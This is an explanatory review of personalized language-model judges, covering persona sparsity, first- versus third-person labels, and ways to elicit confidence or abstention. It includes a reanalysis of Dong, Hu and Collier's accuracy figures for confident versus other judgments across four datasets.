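# Stated Confidence and Abstention in Personalized Language-Model Judges

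## What is a personalized judge, and why should it be able to say it does not know?

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that assesses the output of other systems in place of a human rater. Most commonly, it takes a question and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers use such judges because they are cheap and can rate far more text than people can. "Better" usually means better for people in general. A personalized judge also receives a persona, which is information about one particular person, and predicts which answer that person would prefer.

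Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested personalized judges against the choices of real people. In their basic prompt, the model receives a user profile, the user's question, and answers from assistants A and B, and it replies with the letter of the answer the user would most likely prefer. For example, the profile might describe a married woman of 34, born in Kenya and living in Britain, with a degree, a full-time job and a Christian affiliation. She has asked whether assisted dying should be legal. Answer A lays out the arguments on each side without taking a position, while answer B argues for legalization with safeguards. The judge must output A or B, although the profile offers at most a weak hint about which one she would prefer.

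The persona would be unnecessary if people mostly liked the same answers. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Garbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) computed a separate ranking of models for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of competing models. The personal rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the ranking for all users when computed with Bradley–Terry coefficients, a standard way of turning votes into rankings. The correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, another such method. This gap suggests that the size of the divergence depends heavily on the method, and a ranking based on one person's votes is likely to be noisy with either.

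*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct measure. It had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. Individual annotators disagreed with the majority label on 20.2% of the harmlessness items and 23.3% of the helpfulness items. Even a judge that always predicted the majority label correctly would therefore be wrong about an individual annotator roughly one time in five. The rate of disagreement with other people is probably higher, because each annotator's own label counted toward the majority.

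### How developers use these judges

Personalized judges already help to build and evaluate systems. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had language models infer what sort of user might prefer each of two replies. They then gave each persona to OpenAI's GPT-4o and counted the persona as accurate if GPT-4o picked the reply that the persona was meant to explain. Personas from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed this check 91% of the time, and the team then used them to train a smaller model to tailor its replies. The check is easier than the task in the invented case above, because each persona was written to explain a preference for one of the two replies.

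Most of these judges have no way to express doubt. The judge prompt in *EpiPersona* (2026) supplies a profile of the user's preferences and allows only two verdicts, "First" or "Second". The judge in *P-GenRM* (2026) can draw on a user's self-description and previously preferred replies, and it outputs a rationale and the number 1 or 2. *PersonalizedRouter* (2025) uses a judge with a user profile to select the best of several models' answers, and the judge may return only the number of an answer. The default judge prompt in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) even recommends speculating about the person's preferences when no context is available.

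### First-person and third-person labels

To score a judge, a researcher needs to know the right answer. A first-person label records the choice that the person made or reported. A third-person label records what someone else who has read the persona thinks the person would choose. Only the first-person label establishes what the person prefers, since a third-person label is also a prediction and can be wrong in the same way as the judge's prediction.

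Dong and colleagues tested how well people can guess a survey respondent's answer from a profile. They recruited 30 annotators in the United States and showed them respondents' profiles, each with a question that had two possible answers. Three annotators guessed the respondent's answer in each of 300 cases. The majority guess was correct in 63.3% of cases, and individual guesses were correct 59.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4 scored 62.3% on the same cases. A judge that always agreed with the human majority would still have been wrong in more than a third of cases.

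A judge can agree with human raters and still disagree with the user. Balepur and colleagues report 90% agreement between GPT-4o and human raters, but the raters were three doctoral students, none of whom was the user in question. The figure shows that GPT-4o interprets a persona much as an educated stranger would.

Newer models did less well on a similar test. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked three annotators to compare personalized replies with generic ones, using attributes drawn from real users' conversations. The judges, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all rated the personalized replies more generously than the annotators did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with the human ones at about 0.37. But the annotators also agreed little with one another (a correlation of 0.325), and they too were judging for strangers.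 The study is good evidence that the models overrate visible personalization, but it cannot show how often they misread the users themselves. Zhang and colleagues write that ideally the user should be the judge.

First-person labels are also noisy, because people change their minds or rate carelessly. He and colleagues did not ask their annotators to repeat any judgments after a delay, and they note that such a retest would have given a ceiling on the accuracy any judge could reach. The ceiling is presumably below 100%, but nobody has measured it for these tasks.

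### Persona sparsity

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to what they call persona sparsity, the condition in which the persona says too little about the matter at hand to predict the person's choice. Their example is a doctor. Knowing that someone is a doctor says little about which drinks they like. (Earlier research on dialogue systems used the same term for a shortage of conversations that reflect a persona, which is a different problem.)

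Sparsity in this sense depends on the question as well as the profile. The doctor's profession might help a lot with a question about hospital funding, but a profile ten times as long might still contain nothing about drinks. The problem is hard to fix in advance because researchers rarely know which facts will matter, detailed surveys are expensive to run at scale, and respondents leave questions blank.

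A judge that must always answer will give its verdict on the doctor's drinks in the same form as a verdict that the profile strongly supports, so readers of the results cannot tell the two apart. Dong and colleagues therefore had the judge state how certain it was, so they could set aside the doubtful cases.

### Four datasets and what counts as right in each

The study draws on four datasets, and "correct" does not mean the same thing in all of them.

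PRISM is the closest to the everyday idea of a personalized judge. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, received up to four replies, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The correct answer is the reply the person scored higher. Dong and colleagues used the first 1,000 samples and, in the forced-choice setting, dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, which removes some of the hardest cases. Their persona listed nine demographic facts, such as age, religion and country of birth. PRISM also contains each participant's own description of their values, which the list of persona variables leaves out.

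OpinionQA uses survey answers rather than chatbot replies. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built it from 1,498 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, together with individual respondents' answers and demographics. The judge sees a respondent's profile, including party and ideology, and predicts which option the respondent chose. The label is the respondent's own answer, and it is unambiguous. Dong and colleagues took one two-option question from each of 15 topics and 200 respondents per question, so their roughly 3,000 cases cover many people but only 15 questions.

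The Empathetic Conversations task draws on *Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022), in which crowd workers read distressing news articles and wrote short essays about their thoughts and feelings. The judge receives two essays on the same article, along with one writer's demographics and personality scores, and must say which essay that person wrote. Because the ground truth is authorship and the writer never chose between the two essays, the task tests whether a model can connect a person with a reaction. Dong and colleagues suggest that the task is hard because very different people respond similarly to upsetting articles.

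Personal Reddit also uses authorship as its ground truth, but its texts often contain clues to the answer. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, built the dataset to test whether language models can infer private facts from what people write online. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 infers where the commenter lives. Dong and colleagues instead gave the judge a profile that included such facts and two texts, one by the target user and one by a user with a similar profile, and asked which text the target wrote. If the profile lists Melbourne as the user's location and one text mentions hook turns, the judge only needs to match the two. Dong and colleagues compare the task to textual entailment (checking whether one passage follows from another) and doubt that it represents genuine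 personalization.

These "users" may not be real people. Staab and colleagues kept their 520 real profiles private and released 525 synthetic examples instead. The case counts that Dong and colleagues give for two of their judges also add up to 525, which suggests but does not prove that they used the synthetic set.

The table gives each judge's accuracy across all its verdicts, including the doubtful ones. Chance is 50% throughout. The model that Dong and colleagues call GPT-4 is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Command R+ is from Cohere, and Llama 3 70B is from Meta.

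| Dataset | Correct answer | GPT-4o | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Reply the person rated higher | 72.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA | Survey option the person chose | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Empathetic Conversations | Essay the person wrote | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| Personal Reddit | Text the person wrote | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 79.6% |

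Dong and colleagues report an average accuracy of 72.5% for GPT-4o across four datasets, but the average falls to 65.1% without Personal Reddit. Thin personas could explain the low accuracy, but so could a weak model or noisy labels. Human annotators given the same profiles did about as badly on OpinionQA (63.3%), which is some evidence that the personas were too thin.

Richer information about the person helps, but only modestly. He and colleagues gave their judges examples of an annotator's past choices, in some conditions with the annotator's spoken reasons for them. They then scored the judges' predictions against that annotator's new choices among three options (prefer A, prefer B, neutral), where chance is 33.3%. Their recommended set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the reasons, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, compared with 48.2% and 50.0% for the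 same model with no personal data. Averaged over all set-ups, the personalized judges did not reliably beat a rule that always predicts an annotator's most frequent label. The judge models in this study are also much less capable than current ones.

Errors on this scale can distort a comparison between two systems. Suppose that 70% of users prefer system X to system Y, and that a judge identifies each user's preference correctly 63.5% of the time, whichever system the user favours. X will then win only about 55% of the judge's comparisons (0.70 × 0.635 + 0.30 × 0.365), so its clear advantage will look marginal. If the errors instead follow a stereotype about the group in the persona, they may favour either system.

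### Coverage, selective accuracy and abstention

Abstention means withholding a prediction, either because the judge declines to give one or because its confidence falls below a chosen threshold. It differs from a tie, which is a claim that the person likes both answers equally. If a judge's predictions are kept on *K* of *N* cases, and *C* of those predictions match the first-person label, its coverage is *K*/*N* and its selective accuracy is *C*/*K*.

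Suppose a judge must answer all ten cases it is given and gets seven right. Its coverage is 100% and its accuracy is 70%. If it can instead abstain on four cases where the persona seems uninformative, and it gets five of the remaining six right, its coverage falls to 60% and its selective accuracy rises to 83%. The four withheld cases count as neither errors nor successes, so the judge loses the two correct predictions it would have made among them.

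Neither selective accuracy nor coverage is very informative without the other. A judge that kept only one of the ten cases and got it right would have a selective accuracy of 100% and a coverage of 10%. Abstention also doesn't automatically improve selective accuracy. If the judge withheld judgment on four cases at random, its expected accuracy on the other six would still be 70%. The gain to 83% depends on the judge expressing doubt in the cases where it is more likely to be wrong, as GPT-4o did to some degree in the tests by Dong and colleagues.

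## How can a judge be made to show doubt?

A judge can state its doubt as a number or as a third answer alongside A and B. Researchers can also infer doubt from how the model reaches a verdict.

### A stated number

In their confidence prompt, Dong and colleagues asked the judge to choose A or B and then rate its certainty from 1 to 100. The prompt explained the scale in five bands, which the table paraphrases.

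| Number | Label in the prompt | What the profile offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Uncertain | Little or no evidence, so the choice rests on faint clues |
| 21–40 | Moderately confident | Some evidence, but incomplete and open to other readings |
| 41–60 | Quite confident | Clear and persuasive evidence that doesn't quite settle the matter |
| 61–80 | Confident | Strong evidence with hardly any ambiguity |
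| 81–100 | Highly confident | Explicit evidence that settles the choice |

The bands describe how strong the evidence in the profile is, not how likely the verdict is to be right. A certainty of 10 is sensible when the profile is uninformative, but the judge will still pick the right one of two answers about half the time. The 10 can't mean a 10% chance of being right, because a judge with those odds should choose the other answer. If one answer is off topic, the judge can be almost sure that the user preferred the other, but the bands still call for a low number because the profile contributed nothing.

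*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) instead prompts a judge with no persona to reason about two responses, mention any uncertainty along the way, and then give a number from 0 to 100 for how likely its verdict is to be correct. That wording seems better suited to predicting errors, while the evidence bands are closer to measuring persona sparsity, which Dong, Hu and Collier wanted to detect. Nobody appears to have compared the two wordings on the same personalized judgments.

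With either wording, the judge gives the number in the same reply as the verdict, which requires only a short instruction and a few extra tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes).

### Models state few distinct values

Models that state their confidence on a scale of 1 to 100 use only a handful of the numbers, so the scale offers far fewer than a hundred useful thresholds. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews that the model had to label as positive or negative. It stated exactly 95 more than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's five most common values made up 96% of all the values it stated, on average over four datasets.

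This clustering limits the choice of threshold, because any threshold must keep or withhold all cases with the same stated confidence together. When Merdjanovska and colleagues withheld the least confident 23.6% of the film reviews, Qwen3-32B was right on 97.9% of the rest. The next available threshold withheld 39.7% and raised accuracy to 98.7%. Reaching 98% required this higher threshold, because the 140 additional reviews it withheld all had the same stated confidence.

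Their remedy uses information that the model computes anyway. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write. When the model writes "95", it may also have given a substantial probability to an 8 in place of the 9, and the written number hides this. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore average over all the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities:

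confidence = Σ 10*d* × P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* × P(units digit = *d*), with *d* running from 0 to 9 in both sums.

Suppose the model writes 95. For the tens digit, it gave 9 a probability of 70% and 8 a probability of 30%. For the units digit, it gave 5 a probability of 80% and 0 a probability of 20%. The weighted confidence is 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + 0.8 × 5 = 91. If the model wrote 95 in another case with near-certain digits, the weighted confidence would stay close to 95, so a threshold could separate the two cases even though the model wrote 95 in both. The formula treats the digits as independent, which is an approximation.

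On SST-2, this weighting increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and 98% accuracy required withholding only 28.1% of the reviews. But the method mostly makes the confidence values finer and does little to help them separate right answers from wrong ones. It raised the average AUROC over the four datasets only from 0.661 to 0.670. AUROC, a standard measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not supply.

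Changing the confidence scale also helps a little. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026; first titled *Rescaling Confidence*) tested six models on knowledge and mathematics questions. On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 in 68% of cases. Every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a 0–20 scale. On a measure of this separation that adjusts for question difficulty, where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89.

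Other changes of scale were harmful. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' answers clustered near the top, and GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69. Shortening the scale doesn't reliably prevent clustering either. When Merdjanovska and colleagues shortened theirs to 0–9, Qwen3-32B put most of its answers on the top two values, and its confidence was about as useful as before for deciding which cases to withhold.

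These experiments did not involve personas. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, Llama 3 70B also kept its numbers within a narrow range, while some other models' numbers were distributed more like a bell curve. GPT-4o put 871 of its 991 PRISM predictions on the low side of a threshold of 80, whereas Qwen3-32B's numbers on film reviews clustered at 95. The evidence bands may partly explain this difference, because they reserve high numbers for explicit evidence, but the models and tasks also differ, so it is hard to tell.

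### A tie option

Dong and colleagues also tested a prompt that offered a third verdict, C, for a tie. The judge returned only a letter, so its output was no longer than with the basic prompt. To score this version, they added cases in which the correct answer was a tie, which made up about 20% of the total. On PRISM, a tie meant the person had scored the two replies within 10 points of each other. OpinionQA and Personal Reddit have no ground truth for ties, so the researchers left both datasets out of this test.

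On Empathetic Conversations, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 59.1% without a tie option (chance is 50%) to 41.7% with one (chance is 33%, since there are three answers). Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the models rarely choosing a tie, and they advise against offering the option in practice.

The drop is weaker evidence against ties than it looks. The two accuracies come from different sets of cases, because the forced-choice version excluded the ties. A judge that never chose C would get every tied case wrong, so its accuracy would fall from 59.1% to about 47% even if it judged the other cases as well as before. The 33% baseline is also too low. Choosing randomly between A and B would give about 40%, which GPT-4o barely beat.

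The labels for this dataset are also odd. The ground truth is authorship, so no pair can really be tied. Yet the test counted a pair as tied when the essays' empathy or distress scores were nearly equal, so a judge that correctly identified the author would still have lost the point.

The PRISM results don't fit the explanation well. GPT-4o scored 72.7% with the tie option and 72.8% without it. If a fifth of the cases were ties and GPT-4o almost never chose the tie option, it would have needed about 91% accuracy on the remaining pairs to score 72.7%. More likely, GPT-4o recognized a fair number of the ties, or ties made up less than 20% of the cases. A count of tie verdicts would settle this, but Dong and colleagues don't give one.

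A judge that handles ties perfectly may still be bad at expressing doubt, because a tie is a claim about the person, not about how much the judge knows. The woman who asks about assisted dying may have a firm view that her profile doesn't reveal, and then the judge should answer "I cannot tell" rather than "tie". But if another profile states outright that its owner doesn't care whether answers are formal or casual, the judge can predict a tie with high confidence between two replies that differ only in tone. The tie prompt did not include an instruction to choose C when the profile was uninformative, so the rarity of ties is weak evidence about whether the models could have expressed doubt.

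He and colleagues have their judge predict ties separately from winners. The judge first predicts whether the annotator has any preference between the two replies. If it predicts a preference, it then uses a second prompt to predict which reply the annotator prefers, with only past examples in which that annotator preferred one side. This takes up to two calls per case. The judge must still give a definite answer at both steps, and neither prompt lets it report that the examples are uninformative.

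A stated confidence number has a practical advantage over an extra verdict such as "tie" or "cannot tell", because a researcher can compute accuracy and coverage at a threshold of 60, 70 or 80 from the same set of replies. With an extra verdict, the cutoff is already built into the judge's answers, and changing it means rewriting the prompt and running every case again. Dong and colleagues prefer numbers for this reason, although stated values cluster, so some changes of threshold will make no difference.

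### An explicit "cannot tell" answer

The most direct approach would be to offer the judge a third option for when the profile doesn't contain enough information. There appears to be no published test of this with personas or user profiles. Dong and colleagues did not allow it. If a model refused to answer or ignored the required format, they asked again, up to four times, until they could extract a verdict. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable responses to a profile with too little information, but asking again replaced them with guesses.

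A test of whether a judge abstains would have to define what counts as abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which examines how models handle unanswerable questions, uses a second language model to classify each reply. Under its instructions, phrases such as "I don't know" and other expressions of high uncertainty count as abstentions. With a rule this broad, a personalized judge that picked answer A but added that it was far from sure might count as having abstained. Requiring a fixed letter for "cannot tell" would avoid the ambiguity, and a program could read it without a second model.

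*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) separately records the final answer in each reply, with a special value if the model declined, and any confidence the model stated. This approach would also suit personalized judges, since it would show whether a judge declines in the cases where it also states low confidence. Giving the judge the option to decline would take almost no extra work, but the wording of the prompt would determine how often it declines, and a researcher who found the coverage too low could not loosen the criterion afterwards.

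### Signals the judge does not state

The remaining methods leave the judge's answer format alone and measure something about how it reached its verdict.

If the verdict is a single letter, the token probability that the model assigned to that letter can serve as its confidence, which requires no extra output. But *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, and that they rise above 0.999 when the judge replies in a structured format, so they barely differ between cases. In three Qwen3.5 models, the AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, meaning that the probabilities tended to be higher when the judge was wrong.

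Qi and colleagues instead extract confidence from the judge's written reasoning. Their judge breaks its task into smaller checks, and the method measures, among other things, whether the results of those checks agree with the final verdict. This raised the AUROC for the Qwen3.5 models to between 0.56 and 0.70 without further calls to the judge. The method relies on judgments that consist of checkable claims, and a prediction about someone's taste may not divide into such claims as easily.

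**Agreement across repeated votes.** A researcher can ask the judge the same question several times, with some randomness in its replies, and use the winning answer's share of the votes as the confidence. Four votes take about four times as much computation as one. They can also split only three ways (4–0, 3–1 or 2–2), so this signal is even coarser than a stated number.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) used gpt-6-luna as a judge with user profiles, having it choose between two answers four times for each prompt. All four votes agreed on 73% to 79% of prompts. The benchmark assigned these unanimous cases a probability of about 0.9, so it could not distinguish a slight but consistent preference from an overwhelming one. The judge also favored whichever answer came first, enough that it would pick the first of two otherwise evenly matched answers roughly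 56% to 62% of the time. Keeping the answers in the same order would reproduce that bias in every vote, so some of the votes should use the reverse order.

The benchmark uses the judge's choices to measure what users prefer. The agreement therefore shows that the judge is consistent, not that real users would agree with it. A judge that relies on a stereotype about the user's age or religion could give the same wrong answer four times in a row.

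**Simulated annotators.** Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduce more variety into the votes. They collect a few past preference judgments from each of several human annotators and run the judge once with each annotator's examples in the prompt. With *N* annotators, the confidence in a case *x* is

*c*(*x*) = max over *y* of (1/*N*) × Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, examples from annotator *j*), with *j* running from 1 to *N*.

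Here *y* is one of the two possible verdicts and *p* is the token probability the judge assigns to it. If five simulated annotators assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 to answer A, the average is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.6. The method requires token probabilities and labelled examples from people. With five simulated annotators, it also requires five runs with longer prompts.

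Some of the benefit comes from the variety alone. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' real preferences with random ones, GPT-4 Turbo still reached an AUROC of 0.705 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot replies, compared with 0.723 using the real preferences and 0.642 using the ordinary token probability. On a dataset of summaries, the random preferences gave almost no improvement in AUROC and the real ones gave a small one.

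The method would need changes before it could work for a personalized judge, because it estimates whether most annotators would agree with the verdict. Disagreement among the simulated annotators signals that people differ on a question, but a persona could be most useful on those questions. Annotators might split evenly between a recipe with meat and one without, even though the choice is obvious for a user whose profile says she is vegan. One possible adaptation is to draw all the sets of examples from the same user's past choices.

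Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, also found that with GPT-4 as the judge, agreement with human labels did not always rise with confidence, whether confidence came from simulated annotators or plain token probabilities. Raising the confidence threshold is only useful if the cases above it are more accurate, and statistical guarantees for such judges depend on the same assumption. They therefore train a small neural network to produce the confidence from many runs of the judge, one for each non-empty subset of each annotator's examples. Five examples from each of five annotators would require 155 runs per case.

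**Internal read-outs.** *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the human label from the numbers a model computes internally before it produces a verdict. The judge stays unchanged. The method needs a model whose internals are open to inspection, a set of human labels, and one run of the judge for each order of the answers.

The probe's largest gains over the verdict margin came on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the superficially better answer is deliberately the worse one. The verdict margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. As a guide to when the judge should abstain, it scored 0.431, worse than chance, on a measure that summarizes performance across all levels of coverage. The probe's confidence improved on that score by 0.39. This advantage shrank as surface features such as length became less informative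 about the human label, and it disappeared on benchmarks where length was uninformative. Personalized judging of ordinary chatbot replies may be closer to those benchmarks than to LLMBar. A personalized probe would also need first-person training labels, which are scarce.

### How the signals compare

Two of these studies tested several signals on the same cases. The table gives the AUROC for each signal and the number of tokens it uses relative to asking for the answer alone, which Merdjanovska and colleagues measured. Judge prompts often contain two long replies, so adding a stated number would probably increase the token count by a smaller proportion there.

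| Signal | GPT-4 Turbo, chatbot replies (Jung and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo, summaries (Jung and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B, four classification datasets (Merdjanovska and colleagues) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.550 | 0.548 | 0.661 | 1.7× |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.642 | 0.731 | 0.623 | 1.0× |
| Agreement of four votes | – | – | 0.573 | 4.0× |
| Average of four stated numbers | – | – | 0.678 | 6.8× |
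| Two best guesses, each with a number | – | – | 0.689 | 2.3× |
| Stated digits weighted by probability | – | – | 0.670 | 1.7× |
| Simulated annotators | 0.723 | 0.755 | – | – |

GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence was barely better than chance and well behind its token probability, but Qwen3-32B's was slightly ahead of its token probability. The difference could come from the models or from the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo predicted which of two texts most people would prefer, which is closer to personalized judging than Qwen3-32B's task of labelling film reviews. But GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) concludes that token probabilities are no longer uniformly preferable for judges. On its three benchmarks, the leading proprietary models released after 2025 kept their accuracy when they had to state their confidence, while earlier ones lost some.

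Stated confidence also seems to predict correctness better than token probability when the model reasons before answering. When Merdjanovska and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason first, the AUROC of the token probability fell from 0.623 to 0.529, while that of the stated number stayed at 0.659. This is probably because the reasoning already determines the answer before the model writes it, so the final token's probability is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

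These comparisons depend on how researchers handle the clustering of values. A common measure is the area under a curve that plots accuracy as a method withholds more cases. If researchers draw straight lines between the few thresholds that exist, they give a method credit for intermediate settings that nobody could choose. For Qwen3-32B, agreement across four votes ranked first of five methods with straight lines, but last when Merdjanovska and colleagues counted only the available thresholds.

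None of these comparisons gave the judge a persona. Dong and colleagues chose stated numbers because they are simple and because earlier research on other tasks had found them better than token probabilities. They left a comparison of methods to future work. The repeated votes by gpt-6-luna involved user profiles, but the benchmark had no first-person labels to test whether agreement among the votes predicts accuracy. The case for using stated numbers with personalized judges therefore rests mostly on convenience and on results from other tasks.

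## How much better do its confident judgments match the person?

On PRISM, GPT-4o's confident judgments matched the person's own choice 90% of the time, compared with 70% for its other judgments. On OpinionQA, the figures were 80% and 60%. These are the strongest results in the main experiment by Dong and colleagues. Most other combinations of model and dataset showed smaller gains or none, and several had too few confident judgments to tell.

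### How the experiment worked

Dong and colleagues gave the prompt with the 1–100 certainty scale to GPT-4o, Command R+, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5. They counted a prediction as confident if the stated certainty was 80 or higher, a threshold they set by hand and applied to all four models. In the prompt's scale, 80 is the top of the second-highest band.

Dong and colleagues sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, which let the model sometimes depart from its most probable token, and with top-p at 0.95, which excluded the least probable tokens. The replies were therefore partly random, so a second run would have moved some cases across the threshold. Dong and colleagues do not report repeated runs that would show how many.

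On PRISM, the judge was given only the first turn of each conversation. Besides near-ties, the researchers removed answers written by the same model as the judge, because models tend to favour their own text. They also removed refusals, which people usually rate poorly. Removing refusals probably makes the task harder, since a judge could often identify the refusal as the less popular answer without any information about the user.

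They also randomized the order of the two answers. This keeps a preference for the first answer from systematically raising or lowering the judge's score, although individual verdicts may still depend on the order.

The overall accuracies that Dong and colleagues report match the accuracy of the confident and remaining cases combined, apart from small discrepancies. The higher accuracy on confident cases therefore comes from leaving out the other cases, and does not show that asking for a certainty rating improves the verdicts.

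### Accuracy by model and dataset

The table gives the percentage of predictions that were correct, with counts in brackets. It omits percentages for groups of five or fewer cases.

| Dataset | Judge | Confident cases | Remaining cases | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | GPT-4o | 90.0% (108/120) | 70.3% (612/871) | +19.7 |
| PRISM | Command R+ | 89.3% (133/149) | 68.9% (587/852) | +20.4 |
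| PRISM | Llama 3 70B | 75.2% (570/758) | 62.5% (150/240) | +12.7 |
| PRISM | GPT-3.5 | 67.3% (520/773) | 59.5% (135/227) | +7.8 |
| OpinionQA | GPT-4o | 80.2% (385/480) | 60.2% (1,526/2,535) | +20.0 |
| OpinionQA | Command R+ | (2/2) | 61.6% (1,856/3,013) | – |
| OpinionQA | Llama 3 70B | 70.6% (964/1,366) | 56.6% (928/1,640) | +14.0 |
| OpinionQA | GPT-3.5 | 56.8% (1,641/2,890) | 56.9% (58/102) | −0.1 |
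| Empathetic Conversations | GPT-4o | (4/4) | 58.8% (295/502) | – |
| Empathetic Conversations | Command R+ | none | 54.1% (276/510) | – |
| Empathetic Conversations | Llama 3 70B | 50.2% (240/478) | 51.6% (16/31) | −1.4 |
| Empathetic Conversations | GPT-3.5 | 53.0% (250/472) | 48.3% (14/29) | +4.7 |
| Personal Reddit | GPT-4o | 93.8% (228/243) | 95.0% (266/280) | −1.2 |
| Personal Reddit | Command R+ | 95.6% (345/361) | 97.6% (160/164) | −2.0 |
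| Personal Reddit | Llama 3 70B | 94.6% (492/520) | (5/5) | – |
| Personal Reddit | GPT-3.5 | 79.3% (375/473) | 66.7% (34/51) | +12.6 |

These percentages are calculated from the counts and sometimes differ slightly from the ones in the paper. For example, Dong and colleagues report 90.8% for GPT-4o's confident cases on PRISM, but 108 of 120 is 90.0%. In twelve places, the published percentage matches one more correct answer than the count gives, so the counts may contain a rounding error. A difference of one case does not change the main results.

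**GPT-4o**'s confident judgments were correct 90% of the time on PRISM and 80% of the time on OpinionQA. They were wrong about a third as often as its other judgments on PRISM, and half as often on OpinionQA. A researcher who did not use the confidence ratings would keep every judgment, so the practical gain is the improvement over the accuracy on all cases. That accuracy was 73% on PRISM and 63% on OpinionQA, so the gain is about 17 points on each.

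Gains of this size would make comparisons between systems more informative. Suppose again that 70% of users prefer system X to system Y. A judge with GPT-4o's overall accuracy on OpinionQA would give X only about 55% of the wins. A judge with 80.2% accuracy would give X about 62% (0.70 × 0.802 + 0.30 × 0.198), which is closer to the true 70% but still too low. This assumes that users in the confident cases also favour X by 70 to 30, which may not be true.

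On Personal Reddit, confidence made no clear difference. GPT-4o was right about 95% of the time in both groups, so even perfect confidence ratings could have added only about five points to its overall accuracy. It seems to match texts to profiles well even when it doesn't state high confidence.

On Empathetic Conversations, GPT-4o made only four confident judgments. All four were correct, but a judge that is right 58.8% of the time would get four in a row about 12% of the time by luck, so we can infer very little about how accurate its confident judgments would be on a larger sample. The rarity of high confidence ratings is consistent with the difficulty of the task.

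Command R+ did about as well as GPT-4o on PRISM. On OpinionQA, it stated a certainty of 80 or more in only two of 3,015 cases. It got both right, but two cases are too few to show a gain. Dong and colleagues describe both models as reaching 80% accuracy or more on confident cases, but for Command R+ the evidence of a gain comes entirely from PRISM.

GPT-3.5's confidence was uninformative on OpinionQA, where the model rated nearly every prediction as confident and was right 57% of the time in both groups. On PRISM the gain was about 8 points, only just distinguishable from zero. The difference was larger on Personal Reddit, but the remaining group had just 51 cases, and the 95% interval ran from about −1 to +26 points.

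Llama 3 70B's confidence was more informative than GPT-3.5's but still failed badly on Empathetic Conversations. The model stated a certainty of at least 80 in 478 of 509 cases and was right in half of them, the rate expected by chance. According to the prompt, ratings this high should mean that the profile contains strong evidence about which essay the person wrote. GPT-3.5 did much the same on this dataset.

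### Is GPT-4o's confidence really better than Llama 3's?

A confidence threshold of 80 was far stricter for GPT-4o, which reached it in 12% of PRISM cases, than for Llama 3, which reached it in 76%. A judge that gives high numbers only in its clearest cases will tend to have a more accurate confident group. This may partly explain why the difference in accuracy between confident and remaining cases on PRISM is 19.7 points for GPT-4o and 12.7 for Llama 3. The table therefore gives weaker support than it seems to for Dong and colleagues' conclusion that Llama 3 is much worse than GPT-4o at stating its confidence.

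AUROC allows a fairer comparison because it also counts the correct predictions that a strict threshold withholds. If each prediction is treated as either confident or not, the AUROC calculated from the counts is 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for Llama 3 on PRISM, and 0.56 and 0.57 on OpinionQA. At this threshold, Llama 3's confidence separated right from wrong predictions about as well as GPT-4o's did.

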